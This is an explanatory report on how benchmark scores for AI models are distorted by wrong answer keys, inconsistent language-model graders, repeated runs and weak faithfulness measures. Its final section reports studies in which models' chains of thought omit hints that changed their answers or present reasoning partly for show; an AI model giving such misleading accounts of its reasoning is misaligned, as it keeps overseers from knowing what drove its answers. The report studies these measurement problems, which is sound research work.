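*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) derives a related test from the common practice of reporting an average score. If the total score captures all the information the answers contain about ability, success on every valid question must correlate positively with it, so a question with a negative correlation is suspect. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions flagged by the paper's methods. The test is less reliable when a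 benchmark measures several skills, because a valid question about one skill can correlate negatively with a total that mostly reflects the others.

A few invalid questions can greatly change a model's ranking when strong models have solved nearly everything else. Truong and colleagues cite the revision of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last place to second place after the revision.

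Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a fourth parameter to the IRT model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter, d, is the chance that an extremely able model gives the answer in the key. It should be close to 1 on a valid item, however difficult. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and rank the items by how much better d = 0 fits the answers. A higher rank means stronger evidence that success falls with ability.

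The test used about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks and answers from 114 models. Labels were wrong for 98% of the 100 highest-ranked items and 95% of the top 200. These figures leave out items where both answers were defensible. Ranking by low discrimination in the two-parameter model gave 95% for the top 100 but only 72.5% for the top 200.

GPT-5.4 made most of the judgements about which labels were wrong, after reading arguments from other strong models. It was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from that group left the 98% precision unchanged, but strong models may share the same mistakes. With only seven models, precision for the top 100 dropped to 71%.

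A valid question can produce the same pattern as one with a wrong key if weak models guess while strong ones all choose a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel suggest that this happened on GPQA Diamond, where the method flagged 6 of 165 questions even though they assumed that the experts' keys were right. An evaluator who deleted flagged items without checking them could discard evidence of an excess decline.

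The method also can't use an item that every model fails, because the answers don't vary with ability. Land and Bikel checked all 27 such items by hand and judged 22 to have wrong labels and the other five to be matters of taste. Most of the 27 asked models to choose the better of two responses, where random guessing would match a correct label half the time. Universal failure is weaker evidence of a wrong key when the question is open-ended, since a model can't easily guess the answer.

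### When errors rise with difficulty

Testing whether harder questions have more errors requires difficulty labels that don't depend on which questions the models got wrong. The MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels meet this requirement. On a multiple-choice version of MATH, Land and Bikel's method flagged fewer than 1% of the items at every level.

By contrast, on RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses, the method flagged 15% of the easy chat items, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. The hard items pair a short response labelled as better with a long, well-formatted one containing an error. This design made many of the labels wrong, because many of the short responses were too brief to answer the question. For one request for a program, the response labelled as better was a single sentence describing the program, while the one labelled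 as worse contained working code.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, selected because leading models could not answer them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checked version that a team at Alibaba published in February 2026.

Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose or wrote the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

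One faulty question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both models are identical. The original key gave a rate below 1 because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

Zhai and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had contained an error. The table shows four of the models. The overall gains imply that these repaired questions made up about 26% of the test, so we can calculate the scores on the remaining questions.

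| Model | All questions: before and after | Repaired questions: before and after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40%, 48% | 19%, 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39%, 47% | 20%, 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33%, 43% | 14%, 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20%, 29% | 8%, 43% | 24% |

The repaired questions look easier than the rest, especially for weaker models. On the other questions, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many as Grok 4.1, but on the repaired ones it solved only about 14% more. Undetected defects among the other questions don't readily explain this difference, because they would lower both models' scores by the same proportion.

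The corrections may have made the questions easier by adding missing information. The experts may also have found simpler questions easier to repair, leaving the most difficult ones in the uncertain group. More worryingly, they may sometimes have adopted answers the models already agreed on, which would raise every model's score and narrow the gaps between them. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions and that agreement between models did not count as proof. Comparing models that helped with the corrections against models that didn't would be a better safeguard, but Zhai and colleagues don't say which models helped. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, much like its competitors, so there is no obvious sign that the corrections favoured it.

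The original HLE scores were clearly too low, but the gain of 30 to 40 points does not isolate the effect of the errors, because the repaired questions may also differ from the originals in difficulty.

### Revisions that add new errors

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Models tended to score lower on questions that broke several rules, and removing questions with writing errors changed the models' rankings more than removing random questions did.

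MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. Scores fell, as intended, but Balepur and colleagues found some implausible options and some questions with more than one right answer. Part of the drop from MMLU to MMLU-Pro may therefore be a measurement artefact.

Land and Bikel traced one such error through three benchmarks. In a calculus problem about how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls, the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro, the key changed to 198.7 metres, even though 209.1 was among the options. The wrong key was then carried over into JudgeBench, where models pick the better of two responses. The two responses give 198.7 and 202.7 metres, so a model that solves the problem correctly has no right answer to choose.

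## Graders and repeated runs that disagree more on hard items

An answer key works only for short answers. Essays, proofs and long explanations need a grader, which in AI evaluation is often another language model. Even when the question is sound, a grader can misjudge the answer, perhaps more often when the answer is hard to check.

Suppose a model truly succeeds on 60% of both easy and hard items. On easy items, the grader accepts 98% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones, so the measured score is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 60%. On hard items, it accepts only 80% of correct answers, perhaps because it can't follow unusual arguments, and 5% of incorrect ones, so the measured score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 50%. The score falls by about ten points even though the model's true success rate is the same.

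An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can undo this. If A is the share of answers accepted, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, the true success rate T is:

T = (A − f) / (s − f)

For the hard answers, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

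The denominator, s − f, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. If s and f are the same at both difficulty levels, the measured fall in success is J times the true fall. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader accepts 90% of correct and 30% of incorrect answers, so J is 0.6. With that grader, the fall from 73% to 12% in this report's first example would appear as a fall from 74% to 37%. A grader can therefore create or steepen a fall only if its error rates change with difficulty.

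Graders can also be too lenient. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If a grader made errors at these rates on whole answers, a true success rate of 12% would appear as 21%. A grader that becomes more lenient as answers get harder could hide a real decline.

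### Calibrating at each level

To estimate s and f, the evaluator needs a calibration set of answers that people have also graded. The table shows how the opening example changes with different calibration sets.

| Calibration set | Easy score | Hard score | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Easy answers only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Both levels pooled equally | 66% | 54% | 11 points |
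| Each level separately | 60% | 60% | None |

Pooling gives a slightly larger fall than no correction, because it divides the uncorrected difference by a J below 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious version of this problem when comparing two models on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, one grader's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one calibration for both models could produce a confidently negative estimate when the true difference was positive. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between difficulty levels.

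Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the test answers differ from the calibration answers. Fiedler points out that this holds only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether the answer is correct. Answers that are hard to check violate that condition. Drawing the calibration answers at random from the same model and difficulty level avoids the problem.

The correction also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 hard test answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Grading more test answers could lower it only to 3.4, because s and f would still be estimated from the same calibration set. With equally large samples at the easy level, the 95% interval for the change between levels would be about plus or minus nine points. Extra human grading would help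 most here on correct answers, where the grader errs most. When J is close to zero, no realistic sample is large enough, and the evaluator needs a better grader.

### Whether graders get worse on harder answers

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight language models as graders of students' science answers. Each model received the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and assigned one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". The researchers fitted an IRT model with the graders as test takers and the student answers as items, then sorted the answers into five bins by difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. In the hardest bin of one data set, Gemma-3-12B matched the experts' label on 16.6% of answers and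 Llama-3.1-8B on 2.1%.

Part of this decline arises because the study estimated difficulty from the same graders' mistakes. If 17 graders each had a 60% chance of being right on every answer, sorting the answers by how many graders got them right would still produce a "hardest" fifth with about 43% accuracy and an "easiest" fifth with about 77%. But chance doesn't explain all of the decline, because the graders did share trouble with certain answers. When Cong and colleagues split the graders into random halves, the difficulties estimated from the two halves correlated at about 0.79, whereas chance alone would give a correlation near zero.

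These grading errors could raise or lower scores. When answers were hard to grade, graders tended to mark correct work as only partially correct, which lowers a score that counts only fully correct answers. They also often marked partially correct work as correct, which raises it. The net effect depends on the mix of correct and partially correct answers. The study doesn't establish that graders do worse on harder questions, because a hard-to-grade answer, such as a vague reply about a simple circuit, may come from an easy question.

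An earlier study, *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), did sort by question and found the opposite pattern. Three Llama models graded answers to university exam questions labelled easy, medium or hard. When they scored answers one at a time, their scores correlated better with experts' grades on hard questions than on easy ones. The researchers suggest that graders may lack the course knowledge needed for easy questions.

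A correlation is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how widely the true grades vary. If a grader's random errors have a standard deviation of one point, its scores correlate at 0.89 with true grades whose standard deviation is two points, but at 0.71 with true grades whose standard deviation is one. Easy questions on which most answers earn similar marks would therefore show a lower correlation even if the grading were equally good. A correlation also misses one-sided error, since a grader that deducted two points from every hard answer would keep the same correlation. The average difference from the experts' grades at each level would be more informative.

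Having people check only the answers on which human graders disagree may miss the ones that language models grade erratically. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, October 2026), from the group behind the 17-grader study, compares human and language-model ratings of 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. After the analysis adjusted for summary quality and rater strictness, the ratings that were still erratic among people were mostly not those that were erratic among models, with a correlation of 0.145. Models had more difficulty rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more difficulty rating coherence.

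### Generalizability theory

Even without human grades, an evaluator can measure how much graders disagree. Generalizability theory does this by splitting the single error term of classical test theory into parts. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* introduces it with the example of a writing test.

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the test should distinguish between. In Brennan's example this is the students, and in a benchmark it is usually the AI systems. A facet is a set of interchangeable conditions of measurement, such as essay topics, items, graders or runs. A system's universe score is its average over all the conditions the analyst would accept, including items and graders the study didn't use. In a crossed design, every grader scores every system's answer to every item.

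Each score then consists of an overall average plus the effects below. The variance of each effect is a variance component.

| Component | Source of the variation | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| System (s) | Some systems are better | Not error |
| Item (i) | Some items are harder | Items |
| Grader (g) | Some graders are stricter | Graders |
| Item × grader (ig) | A grader is stricter on particular items | Items × graders |
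| System × item (si) | A system does unusually well on particular items | Items |
| System × grader (sg) | A grader favours particular systems | Graders |
| System × item × grader (sig) | A grader favours a system's answer to a particular item | Items × graders |
| Run (r) | The same grader scores the same answer differently next time | Items × graders × runs |

Averaging over more conditions shrinks a component by the number in the last column. Relative error is the error in comparing systems that answered the same items and had the same graders:

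σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sg)/n_g + σ²(sig)/(nᵢn_g) + σ²(r)/(nᵢn_gn_r)

Here σ² is a variance, and nᵢ, n_g and n_r are the numbers of items, graders and runs. The formula leaves out general strictness because a strict grader lowers every system's score alike. Strictness matters for a claim about the level of a score, such as "this system solves 60% of the problems". Absolute error therefore includes three more components:

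σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(g)/n_g + σ²(ig)/(nᵢn_g)

The generalizability coefficient, σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(δ)), corresponds to the classical reliability coefficient. Replacing σ²(δ) with σ²(Δ) gives the index of dependability, which is used for absolute claims.

A G study estimates the components from the mean squares of an ordinary analysis of variance. In one of Brennan's exercises, six raters score 100 people on five essays. The mean square for people is 6.20, which is the variance of their average scores times 30, the number of scores in each average. Some of it arises because people's results vary between essays (mean square 1.60) and between raters (0.26). Both mean squares also include the leftover variation of 0.16, so subtracting both removes it twice, and the analyst adds it back once. The component for people is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / 30, or 0.15.

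A D study uses the estimated variance components to calculate the error for different numbers of conditions, such as essay topics or raters. Brennan's main example has a coefficient of 0.74 with three essay topics and two raters. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts 0.85 with six topics, but the D study gives 0.82, because adding topics does not reduce the error from raters' preferences for particular students.

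The analyst also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the claim should hold for other conditions of the same kind, and fixed if the claim concerns only the conditions in the study. Treating the same three topics as fixed raises Brennan's coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data, because the claim then covers only those topics.

### Which error more items cannot remove

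In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran a G study of AI benchmarks in which language models grade open-ended answers. For questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, nine graders scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The systems were 14 models with three prompt set-ups apiece.

Anand reports components of 0.044 for systems, 0.286 for system × item and 0.267 for system × item × grader. The other two follow from the published coefficients. With one grader and unlimited items, only the system × grader component remains as error, and the coefficient is 0.600, so that component must be about 0.029. With 30 items, one grader and one run, the coefficient is 0.463, which implies a run component of about 0.10. The D study then gives:

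| Items | Graders | Runs | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.46 | 0.63 points |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 0.61 points |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.58 | 0.49 points |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.76 | 0.32 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.47 points |

The last column, 1.96√(2σ²(δ)), is the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant at the 5% level. The second, third and fourth designs all take 300 gradings per system. Using ten graders helps far more than using ten times as many items, and repeating the same grader's verdicts barely helps. Ten graders with 30 items even do better than one grader with unlimited items. With 30 items, however, the system × item component would limit the coefficient to about 0.82 no matter how many graders were added.

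The ceiling of 0.600 depends on the choice of graders and their instructions. Anand's nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another grader. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798. On matched material with eight graders, replacing a general 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's grading instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. Asking graders which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986, but the system presented first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

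A high coefficient doesn't rule out bias. About 15% of the answers in Anand's study hit a length limit, so wordy systems lost marks from every grader. In a separate comparison on news summaries, using more items and graders raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, while rank agreement with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Components at each level of difficulty

A benchmark-wide G study averages over easy and hard items, so it can't show whether graders disagree more on the hard ones. To find out, the analyst estimates the variance components separately at each difficulty level. The invented figures below are for a test with 40 items per level and two graders.

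| Component | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| System × item | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| System × grader | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| System × item × grader, and runs | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Relative error variance | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Relative error triples on the hard items, and most of the increase comes from graders who favour different systems. Doubling the number of hard items would reduce the error only to 0.17, while doubling the graders would reduce it to 0.11. If the system × item component had grown instead, adding items would reduce the error more.

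Comparing coefficients between levels would be less reliable, because a coefficient also depends on the spread of true scores. In Zhu's simulations with a fixed grading error rate of 4.72%, a coefficient based on agreement between checklist points ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.52 whether it was calculated from the grader's verdicts or from error-free ones.

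Variance components have a milder version of this problem when items are scored right or wrong. If a model has the same success rate on every item, the variance between its runs is about five times larger at 50% success than at 95%, so the run component can grow just because the items are harder. Below 50% success, the variance shrinks again. An increase in the run component is informative only if it is larger than the change in average score would produce.

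To study the fall in marks from easy to hard items, the analyst can treat difficulty level as a fixed facet, with different items at each level. A grader who is equally strict at both levels then has no effect on the difference in average marks. Graders still add error to that difference because they differ in how much stricter they become on hard answers. If this change in strictness has a standard deviation of six percentage points across graders, the measured fall has a standard error of at least six points with one grader and at least three with four, however many items the test has.

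None of this would expose the artefact in the opening example if every grader shared it. If all the graders reject the same fifth of the correct hard answers, they agree perfectly and no error component grows. Language models trained on similar data could easily share such a bias. Human grades are the only protection against it in this design.

### Conditional errors for one system

Separate G studies give an average error for all systems at each level. Brennan also derived a conditional standard error for each person, which Huebner and Skar (2021) apply to a Norwegian writing test in *Conditional Standard Error of Measurement*. Eight raters scored two texts, one expository and one narrative, from each of 25 pupils. Using only one pupil's scores, the analyst estimates how much they vary between raters, between texts and in the remainder, then divides each component by the number of conditions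 as before.

One pupil's scores had a variance of 8.21 between raters, 23.98 between texts and a residual variance of 4.00. The pupil's conditional standard error is √(8.21/8 + 23.98/2 + 4.00/16), or 3.64 points on a scale from 6 to 30. The average error variance across all pupils corresponds to a standard error of only about 1.5. This pupil's narrative text scored seven points higher than the expository one, which accounts for 90% of the error variance. Adding texts might therefore have reduced the error, while adding raters would have had little effect.

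An IRT-based analysis of the same test gave this pupil the *smallest* standard error of all. The IRT standard error depends on how well the test suits a pupil's overall level, as in METR's horizon estimates, and erratic scores are reported in separate measures of fit. Brennan's version is more useful for finding which source of error grows on hard items. An evaluator can calculate it for one AI system at each difficulty level, from the grid of items and graders, and compare how much error comes from each source.

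Variance estimates for easy and hard items are only worth comparing if they come from enough texts or graders. Two texts give only a rough idea of how much a pupil varies between texts, and many benchmarks have only two or three graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated grades, estimates the variance in strictness between three graders at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With an interval that wide, a doubling of the estimate from easy to hard items would not be evidence that graders differ more on hard ones.

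### Two kinds of repeated run

Repeating the grading and repeating the answering measure different things. If a grader gives the same answer 3 points today and 4 tomorrow, the difference is measurement error for any claim about the model, because the answer hasn't changed. Anand's three runs repeated only the grading, so luck in the answers, such as a system happening to write a poor reply to one question, ended up in the system × item component.

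Agreement between repeated gradings is weak evidence about errors from other sources, such as the choice of grader or the wording of the instructions. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of the same grader with the same instructions agreed at about 0.93. The coefficient for a single grading was 0.74 when other graders and wordings were treated as acceptable substitutes. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run each from three graders raised it to 0.87. The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore chose, but the gap isn't specific to the simulation, because a grader's stable preferences recur in every run.

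Apparent repeat runs can also be copies of earlier ones. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models was saving answers, so 99.8% of the repeat gradings were at first copies of stored responses. The run component came out as zero until Anand noticed the copying.

### Bias and variance in the model's own answers

Repeating the answering shows how consistent the model is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 answers per question from the same model and split its error into two parts:

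error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs, with correct answers counted as 1 and wrong answers as 0. The average squared error is 0.40. The average answer is 0.60, which is 0.40 below the correct value of 1, so bias² is 0.16. The other 0.24 is variance, which makes up 60% of the error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no variance, so all its error is bias.

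The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on items where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers scored the main comparisons with answer keys and automated tests, so inconsistent language-model graders can't explain the trend. On the multiple-choice questions, though, the prompt contained different worked examples in each run, so some of the variance reflects the model's sensitivity to those examples.

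Items that need longer reasoning are usually harder, but difficulty doesn't automatically produce this result. In the right-or-wrong example above, the variance share equals the success rate, so if every item were equally hard, the share would fall with the success rate. The study's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses the probability of each option and can behave differently. For the programming tests, a rising share means a larger proportion of the failures were on tests the model sometimes passed.

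Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same item. They split each science question's runs at the median reasoning length, and each programming task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs were less consistent, with a much higher variance share, but average accuracy was similar in both groups. Length may not have caused the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where it is already unsure. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

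### When run-to-run variation is measurement error

Whether this variance counts as measurement error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. For example, on 100 hard items, model A might have a 60% chance of solving each one, while model B always solves the same 60 and fails the other 40.

| Claim about the hard items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 60% | 60% |
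| At least one success in five attempts | 99% | 60% |
| At least three successes in five attempts | 68% | 60% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 8% | 60% |

For the first claim, variation between runs is measurement error, which makes runs a random facet in generalizability theory. A single run might give model A a score of 55% or 65%, but the average over many runs would settle near 60%. Five runs per item would cut model A's standard error from 4.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Model B's standard error for the wider population of similar items would stay at 4.9, because only new items add information about that population.

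For the last claim, the variation between runs is what the evaluator is trying to measure. Someone who needs a model to get every invoice right cares whether it succeeds each time, and averaging the runs would hide the inconsistency. Suppose a model always solves the same 60% of easy items but has a 60% chance of solving each hard one on any given run. Its average success rate is 60% at both levels, but its chance of solving an item five times in a row really does fall, from 60% on easy items to 8% on hard ones.

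Random mistakes in the model's own work, unlike random error in measuring it, lower average success when one slip spoils a long calculation. Repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of the success rate but does not remove this real drop in performance.

Averaging scores is different from combining answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities from several runs of o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same. Pooling attempts this way creates a new system. Its score is a fair measure of what a user could get by pooling attempts, but it shouldn't replace the model's single-attempt score. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the user may have no second attempt to pool.

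## Chain-of-thought faithfulness, where no answer key exists

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. A chain is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model switches from C to B because of it. If the chain derives B without any sign of that influence, it is unfaithful, even if every line of the derivation is correct.

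In the other AI cases, enough work can usually establish the right score for an item. Experts can correct an answer key, and a search program can identify an impossible puzzle. Nobody can look up the right score for faithfulness, because it depends on a process inside the model. Human labels are only a partial substitute, since the labellers can't see that process either. FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark of expert-labelled chains, illustrates the problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares two versions of its labels. The later version has more labelled chains overall, but the number labelled as after-the-fact justifications of a correct answer fell from 185 to 107.

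### Hints on easy and hard questions

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to MMLU and GPQA questions and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The overall rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Faithfulness was lower on GPQA, the harder benchmark, than on MMLU.

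Chance can produce a gap like this. In Young's own tests of 12 open-weight models, a hint counts as influential if the model's answer changes to the option the hint named. An unsure model might have switched to that option without the hint. Suppose hints really change the answer on 20% of both easy and hard questions, and the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought in half of those cases. If the model also switches to the hinted option by chance on 1% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, without mentioning the hint, the measured acknowledgment rate is 10/21, or 48%, on easy questions and 10/30, or 33%, on hard ones. An evaluator can estimate the rate of chance switches from how often the answer changes to a wrong option that no hint named, and subtract it.

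Such instability can be substantial. Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B hints towards the right answer on problems it had just got wrong. On some of these, it switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It solved 59% of that group on another attempt with no hint.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a different measurement and found the opposite pattern. It tried to read two large models' final answers from their internal activations while the models were still writing. On easy MMLU questions that mainly required recall, the answer was detectable early, and much of the remaining text was for show. On difficult GPQA-Diamond questions, the models appeared to be working out the answer as they wrote. Both results could be right because they measure different properties. A model can work through a hard question and still leave out a hint that influenced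 it, and only the disclosure of hints gets worse with difficulty.

### Corrupting one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, look for a decline within the chain. Their measure works as follows:

1. Take a chain that leads to a correct answer and record the model's confidence. This is the logit of the right answer (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the logit of the best wrong answer.
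2. Corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and delete all the steps after it.
3. Record the confidence again and calculate the percentage lost. If it falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%.
4. Average the losses at each position in the chain. The position with the largest average loss, leaving out the first step, is the "reasoning horizon".

The researchers used 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic puzzles about invented categories and school maths problems. They conclude that the horizon lies 70–85% of the way through the chain and that later steps have little or negative effect on the answer, but their detailed results are more varied.

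| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons are between 70% and 85%. For two models on the logic puzzles, the peak is at the last step, so there are no later steps where influence could decline. Because position in a chain is different from the difficulty of an item, even a clear drop after the horizon would not show that chains are less faithful on problems that need more steps.

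A drop could also occur if the model's confidence were already near its limit. Probabilities have this problem. With one competing answer, a fall in the logit margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability of the right answer only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Ye and colleagues avoid most of the problem by measuring the percentage loss in the logit margin, which is 50% in this example. Gemma may be an exception because its design compresses extreme logits. The researchers divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but this can't correct for the compression because the same constant divides the clean and corrupted margins and cancels out of the percentage.

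The study does not control for redundant steps. If step 5 gives the answer as $18 and step 6 repeats it, corrupting step 6 leaves the correct answer in step 5. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one that earlier steps have made unnecessary.

Deleting the later steps adds another bias. If eight steps contributed equally to the margin, corrupting step 2 and deleting the rest would remove 88% of it, while corrupting step 8 would remove only 13%. The observed peaks come much later than this predicts, so deletion doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could exaggerate a drop after the peak. Corrupting a step while keeping the later ones would avoid this bias.

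The researchers only partly controlled the strength of the corruption. They kept an altered chain only if its length changed by at most two tokens and the text was not much less probable under the model than the original. These limits exclude bizarre edits, but they don't make early and late edits equally damaging. In a long chain, the model may discount the altered step because many correct steps contradict it.

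### One set of chains, three classifiers

Hint studies avoid these problems, but they need a way to decide whether a chain acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a model's answer had changed to the hinted one. A list of text patterns classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models judged the chains that matched no pattern, and it was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone.

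The disagreement was greatest for hints that cite an expert's opinion, which Young calls sycophancy hints.

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and panel: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Patterns and panel: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The two methods agree on 56.5% of these cases. They would agree on 53.7% by chance, because one accepts 97% of the chains and the other 54%. Cohen's kappa (κ), the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

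With such different acceptance rates, κ could not have exceeded 0.064, so its low value does not necessarily mean that the methods disagree almost completely. Sonnet rejected 54 of the 56 chains that the patterns rejected, and hundreds more. The two methods differ mainly in strictness. In a typical disputed chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and "also" arrives at B. The patterns accept this chain because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet accepts a chain only if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

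As with language-model graders, a difference in strictness could create a decline only if it changes with difficulty. It does change with the type of hint, from 43 points for an expert's opinion to 3 points for hints about what an automated grader expects. Harder questions may lead to more analysis after the hint, which could make a strict judge more likely to reject the chain.

Chain length could also affect the results. Young's panel was given only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while median chain length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models. If a model acknowledged the hint late in a long chain, in words that matched no pattern, the panel would miss it. A token limit on the answer causes the same kind of artefact.

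Classifiers don't always differ this much. In a medical study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), researchers edited the details of a case and counted how often neither the chain nor the answer reflected the edit. A word-matching rule gave 72.9% and a language-model judge 74.3%. Classifiers with similar totals can still disagree about individual chains. For Young's grader hints, the totals were within 3 points, but the two methods disagreed on 19% of the chains.

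### Metrics that depend on certainty

Some metrics need no classifier because they use the model's answer probabilities directly. One metric in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) measures how much these probabilities change when the prompt is hidden and the model can see only the chain as it answers. If they change a lot, the prompt must have affected the answer by a route that bypassed the chain. The metric uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

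This metric also depends on entropy, the model's uncertainty about its answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and hiding the prompt always lowers the log-odds of the chosen one by two. The divergence is then 0.01 if the model starts out 99.8% certain, but 0.46 if it starts out 73% certain. Models are usually less certain on harder questions, so their chains could look less faithful there even if hiding the prompt changed the log-odds by the same amount. Jia and colleagues found that the metric depended strongly on entropy in a model trained to repair faulty code, which was often nearly certain of its answers.

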